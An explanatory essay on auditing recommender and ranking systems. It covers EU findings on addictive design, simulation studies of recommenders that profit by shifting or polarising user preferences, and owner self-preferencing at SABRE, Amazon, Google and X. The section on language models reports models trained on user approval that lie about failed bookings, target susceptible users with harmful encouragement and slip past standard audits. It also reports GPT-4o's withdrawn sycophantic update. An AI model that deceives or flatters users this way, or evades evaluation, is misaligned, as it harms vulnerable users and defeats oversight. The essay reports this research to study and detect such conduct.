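Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission doesn't have to show that a particular person came to harm. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to assess those risks.

The European Commission has applied this to overuse on TikTok and Meta's platforms, so far only in preliminary findings that the companies can contest. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), from 6 February, the Commission objects to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommendation system. It says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and it considers TikTok's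 screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

On 10 July, the European Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it asks Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". The Commission based its view on Meta's risk assessments and internal data, published research and interviews with experts. It hasn't announced an experiment of its own.

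Meta answered that parents can now block Instagram at night and cap its use at 15 minutes a day, Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*. But Duffy also describes a report by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University, who judged 66 percent of Instagram's youth safety tools either broken or too hard for a young person to find. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, a maximum Duffy puts at more than $12 billion. By early September, neither company had offered commitments that satisfied the Commission, a spokesperson said in a briefing covered by Eunews (2026).

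*Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Commission's Meta decision "contestable" and describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic. The Commission objects to several features at once, as K.G.M.'s lawyers did, so even a final decision might not establish that the ranking contributes to overuse.

A further preliminary finding against TikTok, on 6 November 2026, comes closer because it concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed responds to interest in a subject by showing more of it, even when the subject is sadness or body image. Unlike the jury in Los Angeles, the Commission can consider what the ranking shows people. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’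 recommendations*, it found that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something, and that the "not interested" button doesn't do enough. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok rejects this as "fundamentally inaccurate" and maintains that users have direct control over what they see.

The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a ranking signal. TikTok could test this change on adults who have asked for less dieting content by removing the signal for a random group of them and leaving scrolling and notifications alone. It could then compare how many dieting videos each group saw, how far people exceeded the time they had planned to spend, and how they felt some months later. If the group without the signal saw fewer dieting videos but did no better on the other two measures, TikTok would have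 shown that its ranking overrides what users ask for, but not that it causes overuse or distress.

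## Testing whether a system gains by changing its users' preferences

A system that maximizes engagement over months can keep people watching longer than they planned either by exploiting tastes they already have or by changing their tastes so that they are easier to predict and please. A click counts the same in both cases, so engagement figures alone can't show which happened. Unlike exposure drift, preference shift changes what people would choose from any feed.

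### A two-round example

Suppose a system can show a user either varied or provocative content in each round. Varied content gets 0.5 clicks a round. Provocative content gets 0.3, but with probability 0.6 it turns her into someone who clicks on provocative content 90% of the time.

A system that looks one round ahead will show varied content, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Over two rounds, varied content earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00. If the system instead opens with provocative content and then shows whatever suits her best, it can expect

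0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.04.

A system that maximizes expected clicks over two rounds will therefore provoke her, even though nobody designed it to change anyone's taste. Provoking her loses 0.2 expected clicks in the first round and adds 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24 in each later one, so the incentive grows with the number of rounds the system optimizes over. Over ten rounds, provoking her once, in the first round, raises the expected total from 5.00 to 6.96 clicks.

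The gain depends on detecting whether the user has changed. A system that couldn't detect this, and so showed provocative content in both rounds, would earn only 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.96.

Looking ahead can also protect users, because the system then accounts for all the effects of its choices on later behaviour, including driving people away. If more than about 5 percent of users quit after the provocative round, the expected total falls below 1.00 and the system does better with varied content. Similarly, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google reported in a 2015 paper that people who saw poor ads learned to ignore ads, and that taking this into account led the company to halve the number of ads in mobile search.

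### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

One apparent remedy is to reward a system only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when a learning method behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they built very simple tests to see what makes a method act on it.

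In one test, a program repeatedly plays a game in which its reward depends on its current move and its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the reward in the next by a full point. A program that learns only from its current reward should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure here because the program gives up reward now to get more later, as the system in the two-round example does by provoking the user.

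Programs trained in the ordinary way, only on their current reward, almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their training settings. Many programs now cooperated, especially in large populations. Each still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better later, so the selection step copied them. A company that trains its ranking on single clicks but keeps whichever version brings the most visits after a month may create the same kind of selection pressure.

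A system can also fail without selection. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs without it. The program mostly repeated its last move, so cooperation usually earned 0 and defection −0.5, and its estimates for the two became about equal.

Krueger and his co-authors also built a small news recommender with several types of simulated users, each with different interests. When the system showed a type of user an article in the top spot, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Types that liked what they saw came back more often. A simple neural network learned to predict what each user would click.

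With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps, one type usually made up nearly the whole audience. A recommender can therefore appear to improve partly because the people it predicted badly have left. An investigator who measures accuracy only among the remaining users would miss this.

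Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into their simulation, so the result doesn't measure how strong that influence is outside it. They found that the training method affects how much a system uses this influence, even when the stated objective stays the same. Population-based training led to larger changes in users only when the recommenders were accurate. Below about 60 percent accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users less than the others did.

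The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each program into another program's environment after every step, so that it couldn't benefit from the changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender. A system trained with a method that passes a simple test may therefore still change its users in a more complicated setting.

### A recommender that polarizes before it pleases

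In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a system that plans ahead. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. They again used Q-learning, but had it count future clicks almost as much as current ones.

The recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that every post from the other side made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from her own side, until that chance reached 75 percent. They based this assumption on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's politics.

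It's easy to see why this rewards provocation. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value. Showing her only left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts would bring her to the limit, and the total would then be

7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 18 clicks.

The trained system behaved much like this. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-leaning users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The centrist user's tastes couldn't change in the simulation, and the system showed that user centrist posts throughout. It used the same strategy on new users with different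 starting preferences.

A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, since training led to the polarizing strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that an owner could give up the polarizing strategy without losing much reward, at least in this simulation.

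The definition of tampering can also be used as a test. A system exploits its influence on users if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences. In the two-round example, a system trained on users with fixed tastes would never open with provocative content, so a system that does is exploiting its influence. The comparison system can't be trained on real users, because their tastes can change, so the test requires a simulator that models people's reactions well.

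### Staying close to a trusted ranking

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed checking a new ranking for preference shifts before launching it, and training it to avoid large ones. The paper tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. They started at around 130 degrees, but their choices became more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there. The users also drifted on their own toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

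The researchers used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train one system to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-run engagement. The system trained for long-run engagement pushed nearly all users' preferences into one small region. The system trained for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

To judge such changes, they also scored each system's recommendations by two other sets of preferences: those the users had at the start, and those they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained new systems to maximize the sum of all three:

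score = engagement by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by preferences under a random feed.

In the two-round example, the provocative opening earns 1.04 clicks. A provocative item is worth only 0.3 by the user's initial taste, even after her taste has changed, so the plan's value by that initial taste is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The first two terms, 1.04 and 0.68, add up to 1.72, compared with 2.00 for varied content, so a system trained on their sum would no longer provoke her.

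The simulation gave these averages:

| System | Engagement by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, trained on the sum | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-sighted, trained on the sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the extra terms, planning ahead raised engagement by 31 percent, but what users chose from the feed had no value when measured by their initial preferences. Training with the extra terms largely corrected this, but it reduced the long-sighted system's engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The improvement in the last two columns is also partly automatic, because those systems were trained to raise these numbers.

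A company can't read its users' preferences directly, as the researchers could in their simulation. The researchers therefore trained a model to infer preferences from 7,500 records of what users had seen and clicked, and to predict how a new ranking would change those preferences. For long-sighted systems trained entirely inside this model, it estimated a total score of 7.17 for the system that maximized only engagement and 15.15 for the system trained on the sum. The true scores were 3.36 and 15.52. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly but badly underestimated how much the engagement-only system changed users' preferences. The model also depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks, which would be harder to get right for real people.

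### No ranking leaves preferences alone

Comparing a system with a random feed makes sense only if the random feed is a fair stand-in for leaving users alone, but random recommendations also influence people. In the two-round example, a random feed that showed provocative content half the time would change the preferences of 30 percent of users in the first round, and the method would count that change as natural. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the same research, acknowledges that anyone who chooses a ranking also chooses how to influence its users. Someone who makes the system short-sighted is still making that choice.

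Using the initial preferences as the standard has a different drawback. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons. A system held to her old preferences would keep showing her little about politics. Some services are also supposed to change people. A program that chooses maths exercises would be useless if its pupils' beliefs about maths never changed.

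*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers the problem more generally, comparing eight ways of defining what a system should maximize when it can affect what people want. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Comparison with a trusted ranking can still be useful, because Carroll and his co-authors treat a large departure from it as a reason to investigate, without claiming that it is harmful. An investigator could also use several trusted rankings, such as newest-first and random, and look most closely at shifts that are large compared with all of them.

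### Users who resist

People can also notice that a feed is changing them and click less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion is a number between −1 and 1. When she clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the current opinions of the people around her and the recommended content. When she doesn't click, the average excludes the recommended content.

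Suppose a user with no social contacts starts with an opinion of 0, and her feed always recommends content at 1. She gives her original opinion a weight of 40 percent, her current opinion 30 percent and the content 30 percent. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43. If she then stops clicking, it falls to 0.18 after one round and 0.08 after two.

The "reactive" user in the model cuts back on clicking gradually. Whenever her opinion moves more than a set distance from where it started, she divides her chance of clicking by a fixed number, such as two. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original opinion, her chance of clicking falls toward zero. The feed then no longer affects her directly, though it can still influence her through friends who keep clicking. She misses content she would have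 enjoyed, so the strategy is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her original opinion.

The model makes resistance look easier than it probably is. Its user remembers exactly what she used to think and drifts back as soon as the feed stops influencing her, whereas a real person may believe her new opinion is correct. The experiment on X also suggests that a ranked feed can keep influencing people through accounts they started following while they used it. If a few users do resist, a system that plans ahead has less to gain from trying to change them, but it still gains from changing those who don't notice.

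### When influence counts as manipulation

Evidence that such a system changes people is not enough to call it manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws four criteria from earlier definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't settle on a definition, because each criterion raises problems.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the recommendation, through the user's preferences, to the reward. Such a path shows only that influencing preferences could increase the reward. A system may have too little data to learn this, and a system with no such incentive may still influence people by accident.

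The intent criterion is meant to exclude accidental effects. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that effect serves its objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the software has a mind, and that the designers remain responsible. Under one proposal they discuss, the test is whether the system had other options, could detect the result, predicted it and benefited from it. For most recommenders, prediction is the hard part to establish, because the software contains no readable forecast of what its choices will do to a person.

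Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and Chan's group call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly says that persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, while manipulation often bypasses them. It is unclear how much a user has to know for influence not to be covert. Although nearly everyone knows that feeds are personalized, few people could say how a particular feed affects their tastes. Asking users directly may not help, because the question can lead them to think that something happened.

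Harm is the criterion most directly related to whether a ranking works against its users, and testing for it requires the same choice of measure and baseline. People also disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful. Making organ donation the default increases the number of donors by relying on people's inertia. Some would call that manipulation for a good cause, and others would say that bypassing people's judgment is itself a harm.

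The two-round system clearly has an incentive to change the user's tastes, because doing so gains it 0.04 clicks. It also passes a reasonable test of intent, because it would stop provoking her if her tastes couldn't change. Whether the influence is covert depends on what she has been told, and whether it is harmful depends on which preferences count, those she had before the change or those she has after it.

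An investigator who only wants to know whether users are worse off can skip most of these criteria, because a ranking can harm people by shifting their tastes accidentally. The criteria matter more to regulators. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent and covertness to clarify what the European Union's AI law should count as manipulation, but a law that requires intent will not cover accidental harm.

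### Language models that learn whom to mislead

Unlike a recommender, which can influence people only through the items it selects, a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice about risky decisions and politics.

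When the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the models soon learned it, despite their earlier safety training. They encouraged harmful choices and agreed with extreme opinions. In one setting the booking software failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad news low ratings.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users susceptible, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from cues about their character and to mislead them, while treating everyone else properly. Its behavior resembles that of the recommender that inferred a user's politics before polarizing her.

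The harm is hard to find when a model targets only susceptible users. Suppose it misbehaves in 90 percent of its conversations with them and never with anyone else. If those users account for 2 percent of conversations, 1.8 percent of all conversations are harmful, and an auditor who reads 100 at random has a one-in-six chance of seeing none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the harm either, because the model scored about the same on them as before training. An auditor would need to look separately at conversations with people who seem dependent or easily led.

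Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying and instead began to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

Most of these models won users' approval without changing what the users wanted. The exception was in conversations about risky decisions, where undecided users gave better ratings later if the model had talked them into the risk. This is close to the two-round example. But Williams and colleagues found that rewarding models over as many as ten steps didn't noticeably increase the harm compared with one or two. They suspect their training method was too unstable over longer periods, so the experiment doesn't settle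 whether planning ahead makes manipulation worse.

### What real systems can show

All the experiments described here on incentives to change preferences used simulated users, so the researchers decided how people would react. Carroll and his co-authors say they chose a setting in which a system that plans for the long term would act on its incentive. These experiments show that standard training methods can find and use ways to gain from changing people, but they can't show how often such ways exist with real people.

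Evidence from live systems addresses parts of the argument. The experiment on X shows that a ranking can change political opinions, but not that X gained from the change. The Chinese sleep campaign increased use of the app, but the researchers think this was because the system discovered tastes people already had. Carroll and Chan's group point out that platforms have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower, which suggests that their systems had learned to exploit people's immediate reactions. Companies such as YouTube and Meta have switched to long-term rewards, partly in response to clickbait, and the group worry that this could produce subtler influence that takes longer to notice.

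In the best-known recent case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version. The case is evidence that training on approval can go wrong in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't show that the model changed what people wanted or singled out vulnerable users.

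A platform could test directly for preference shift by randomly giving some users a ranking that maximizes long-term engagement and others a short-sighted one, then showing both groups the same mix of content for a few weeks. In the two-round example, users who had seen only varied content would click on 30 percent of the provocative items in that mix. Those who had started with provocative content would click on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66 percent. If the ranking had only narrowed what people saw, the two groups would click at the same rate. Google's researchers used this kind of comparison to find that people had learned to ignore ads.

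A difference between the groups would show that the ranking changed people's tastes. To find out whether the system gained from the change, the platform would also have to check whether the users who changed became more profitable, and whether the long-sighted ranking gave up early clicks to change them. A system that never gives up early clicks may still be changing preferences, but probably not for the sake of a later gain.

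Users still have to judge whether the change is harmful. Carroll and Chan's group suggest asking people in advance how they want to use the service, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Someone whose tastes the system has altered may well approve, so the earlier answers protect users better, though a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason not to ask.

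## Testing whether the owner tilts the ranking for its own benefit

In the 1970s, American Airlines began installing terminals for SABRE, its computerized booking system, in travel agencies. When an agent typed a route and a date, SABRE listed flights from many airlines and put American's first. Busy agents mostly booked from the first screen, so a high position was worth a lot of money. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the extra sales from favourable placement were the competitive reason for building the system.

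The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American aviation, adopted rules for booking systems in 1984, and a federal appeals court upheld them the next year, according to a history in the Federal Register (2004). *14 C.F.R. § 255.4 Display of information* required every system to offer a combined display of all participating airlines that was at least as useful as any other it offered, and prohibited the system from using an airline's identity to order the flights.

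Even with the rules in place, Delta accused American in 1986 of a new bias in how SABRE ranked flights by elapsed time, the length of the whole journey. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported Delta's calculation that diverting one $200 round trip a month on each of about 50,000 terminals would cost American's competitors $120 million a year. That figure illustrates the stakes and is not a measured loss. Ranking by elapsed time is reasonable because travellers like short journeys, but an owner that can choose among several reasonable criteria may pick the one that favours its own flights.

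The government let the rules lapse in 2004, after airlines had sold their stakes in the booking systems. The Department of Justice had recommended close scrutiny of any airline that tried to buy back in.

### Comparing the owner's items with similar ones

Few owners are as frank as Crandall, so investigators usually have to infer self-preferencing from the results. One way is to check whether the owner's items rank higher than rivals with the same price, rating and relevance. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, did this with 3,019 real searches by 184 American shoppers who had installed a browser extension. They fitted a regression, which estimates how much each feature is associated with position when the others stay the same:

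position = a + b × Amazon brand + c × sponsored + d × price + e × rating + …

"Amazon brand" is 1 for Amazon's own brands and 0 for everything else. Position 1 is the top of the page, so a negative b means Amazon's brands appear higher than similar products.

Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products. Adjusting for price, reviews, delivery, availability and relevance to the search term reduced the advantage to 3.8 places. This remaining advantage, which the products' visible features couldn't explain, was more than half the roughly 6.6 places gained from a paid placement.

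The main weakness of this test is that good products can look like favoured ones if the investigator can't see what makes them good. Suppose a shop sells eight packs of batteries with the same price and rating, and ranks them only by how often people who see them buy them:

| Position | Purchases per 100 views | Owner's brand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Yes |
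| 5 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | No |
| 8 | 1 | No |

The owner's packs have an average position of 3.5, and the rivals' packs have an average of 5.5. An investigator who doesn't know the purchase rates will get

position = 5.5 − 2 × owner's brand,

which looks like a two-place favour. With the purchase rates included, the result is

position = 9 − 1 × purchases + 0 × owner's brand,

and the favour disappears. In general,

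false favouritism = effect of the unmeasured quality on position × difference in average quality.

Here that is −1 × (5.5 − 3.5) = −2. If the owner's products were worse than they looked, the same error would hide real favouritism.

Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that click and purchase rates, which they couldn't see, might justify the higher positions of Amazon's brands. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay later used shoppers' choices to estimate how appealing products were beyond their visible features. Including this estimate cut the advantage of Amazon's brands from about four places to about two.

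Adding more information to the regression doesn't always help, because some of it may result from earlier favouritism. If the shop put its own batteries at the top last year, they will have more sales and reviews today. Adjusting for sales and reviews would then make the ranking look fair.

The main evidence against such a tilt comes from *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023), which analysed over a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. The study first followed identical products as the default seller changed between Amazon and an independent company, which removes much of the worry about differences in quality. Only one of eight samples showed an advantage for Amazon, a 4.9 percent increase in visibility. The study then compared Amazon Basics products with similar store brands from other sellers and found that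 Amazon's were 46 to 50 percent less visible.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for how well products sold, which could hide past favouritism, but this alone probably wouldn't turn an advantage into a disadvantage of nearly half. They also used anonymous searches and measured visibility across the whole site, whereas the American study recorded what particular shoppers saw. Amazon may also rank its products differently in Europe, in which case the two results don't conflict.

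Another version of the test compares the sales of products given the same rank. If a shop ranks products purely by what buyers want, its own brand in third place should sell about as well as a rival in third place. If its own brand consistently sells less, the shop has probably ranked it too high. This test requires sales figures, which outsiders seldom have.

### Looking for a jump on a known date

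A product's quality rarely changes overnight, but a ranking can. If the investigator knows when the ranking changed, the owner's items can be compared with others before and after that date:

relative jump = (owner's exposure after/before)/(others' exposure after/before).

If views of the owner's items rise from 10 million to 24 million while views of similar items rise from 10 million to 15 million, the owner's items grew 2.4/1.5 = 1.6 times as much, which gives them 60 percent more views than expected from the growth of similar items. The test fails if something else affected the owner's items at the same time.

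The European Commission used changes of this kind in its case against Google. SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024) describes how Google prominently displayed results from its own price-comparison service in 13 European countries. A legal commentary on Mondaq explains that Google also demoted rival services. When the Commission announced its decision in 2017, it reported that traffic to certain rivals fell suddenly after demotions, by 85 percent in Britain and up to 92 percent in Germany. Traffic to Google's service in Britain had grown 45-fold since the conduct began. Google argued that people shopping online want to reach products quickly and that its results helped them do so.

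The Commission fined Google €2,424,495,000. PPC Land reports that the EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in November 2021. Google's last appeal failed on 10 September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). Another commentary on Mondaq quotes the judges' view that self-preferencing is not unfair competition "as a general rule" but that Google's conduct had been discriminatory.

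The traffic figures are good evidence that the ranking moved clicks from rivals to Google. They don't measure how many shoppers paid more or found a worse product, because European competition law doesn't require the Commission to do so. Some shoppers may have been happy with Google's results.

### Whether X raised its owner's reach

Elon Musk's posts on Twitter, now X, are the best-known case of an owner suspected of promoting himself. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2023 that Musk had been upset when President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got about 29 million views and his own got about 9 million. According to Platformer's sources inside the company, engineers then changed the system overnight to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Many users complained the next day that his posts filled their feeds. Musk called the article bogus, and he had separately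 described faults that stopped his posts from reaching his followers.

The sources were anonymous, but the timing of the complaints fits their account. Musk had also told users to "stay tuned" while the company adjusted the algorithm. The report is fairly strong evidence of a boost over a few days but weak evidence of a lasting one.

The code that Twitter published the following month contained separate labels for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and soon removed them. But such statistics can still affect a ranking. If staff test a hundred small changes and drop those that reduce Musk's reach, his posts will gain reach even though no line of code favours them.

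Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, researchers at two Australian universities, looked for a jump in public engagement figures from a later period and found one around 13 July 2024. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent and reposts by 238 percent, and his account gained more than the other prominent political accounts they compared it with.

That was the day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. Interest in Musk's posts would probably have risen sharply even if the ranking had stayed the same, and comparing his account with others can't fully adjust for the effect of his own endorsement. View counts also include views from search, profile visits and links from other sites, as well as from the ranked feed. The study therefore gives reason to suspect that the ranking changed, but not much more.

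X could settle whether its ranker favors Musk by running it on stored feeds with his name replaced by that of an author with a similar audience. Outsiders could ask users who don't follow him to rate his posts and the posts ranked just below them, without showing who wrote them. If users wanted his posts less than the ones below, the ranking would be working against them.

### Hiding the owner's products

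Researchers can also hide the owner's products to find out what users gain or lose from them. Farronato and colleagues did this on Amazon in 2023. Their browser extension removed Amazon's brands from one randomly chosen group's pages, removed an equal number of random products for a second group, and left a third group's pages unchanged. The second group was necessary because hiding any products leaves shoppers with fewer options.

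About 1,550 people chose products in six categories, such as batteries or toilet paper, for a wish list. The researchers bought a third of the participants one of the products they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully. The participants also kept the extension for eight weeks of ordinary shopping.

| Product chosen | Nothing hidden | Amazon brands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand | 9% | 2% |
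| Average price | $21.16 | $20.58 |
| Average star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Average number of ratings | 27,718 | 19,085 |

The substitutes were much like the products they replaced, except that fewer people had rated them. Shoppers didn't search more or visit other shops more often. Those who received a product were about as satisfied with it, but only 158 of them answered the question about satisfaction.

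These results suggest that shoppers lose little without Amazon's brands. The researchers fitted a statistical model to people's choices and estimated that removing the brands would lower consumer surplus by 5.5 percent, or 18 cents per search, while removing random products would lower it by 3.2 percent. By this estimate, shoppers value Amazon's brands somewhat more than the average product.

Hiding a product only tests whether it should appear at all. To test whether Amazon's brands should rank near the top, the researchers used the model to move them down four places, which cancelled their apparent advantage. Consumer surplus fell by 0.33 percent, and by a similarly small amount when they moved the brands down two places. Some shoppers like Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them quickly, and in the model their loss outweighed the gain to everyone else.

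This result is awkward for the EU's Digital Markets Act, which, as Farronato and colleagues note, forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. But the estimate depends on the model, including an assumed figure for how strongly shoppers react to prices. It also uses only eight weeks of data, so it can't show whether shoppers lose later because favouritism discourages rivals from making better batteries. Moving the brands down for everyone is a crude alternative, since a shop could instead rank them high only for people who like them.

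Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025. The researchers say they finished the work before then, and two universities paid for it.

### The American cases against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. In a passage quoted by Jürgensmeier and Skiera, they alleged that Amazon biased its search results toward its own products over ones it knew were better quality. They also alleged that Amazon had filled the results with irrelevant ads. According to the complaint, staff called these ads "defects", and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to accept more of them because they earned more than the company lost from the worse results. Amazon replied that the challenged practices had increased competition and given shoppers lower prices, more choice and faster delivery.

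The allegation about defects closely matches the definition of working against users, because it compares the page Amazon showed with one it could have shown. Amazon's A/B tests could be the best evidence either way, if they recorded what shoppers bought and returned when they saw more ads.

Nobody has yet ruled on these claims. A judge will hear the case without a jury, and on 9 October 2026 refused to delay the trial (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). The trial is planned to start in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). On 4 December, the judge heard economists from both sides disagree about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). Reports on the coming trial mostly describe the claim that Amazon kept prices high across the internet,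 so the judgment may contain little about search results.

California has a similar case about the Featured Offer, the prominent spot that Amazon withholds from sellers whose goods cost less elsewhere. A state court refused to rule for Amazon before trial because there were too many disputed facts about whether the policy helps or harms competition, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*.

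In 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed a separate suit about how Amazon prices the ads in its search results. The suit alleges that Amazon secretly manipulated its ad auctions to take more than $20 billion from about 1.2 million advertisers, according to *How FTC's $20B Amazon Suit May Shake Up Ad Enforcement* (Mon, 2026). Amazon had told advertisers that competing bids set the price. If the highest bidder offers $2 a click and the next offers $1, the winner would expect to pay about $1. But if Amazon sets a hidden minimum of $1.80, the winner pays $1.80 even though no rival bid that much.

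Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus* reports that the FTC alleges surcharges of up to 50 percent on ordinary days and 250 percent during major sales. Amazon disputes this and says minimum prices reflect what the placements are worth and aren't inherently unlawful. The case was still open in November 2026.

If the allegations are true, the direct victims are advertisers. Shoppers lose if sellers raise their prices to cover the cost, but a high minimum could also keep some poor ads off the page. A court could therefore find that Amazon cheated its advertisers without deciding whether its ranking worked against shoppers.

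### Assistants that carry advertising

An AI assistant can promote a product in the same sentences that answer the question, whereas a shop's search page labels most of its ads. Google began showing ads with AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) gives both start dates. Microsoft also sells ads in its Copilot assistant, while Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay ad-free.

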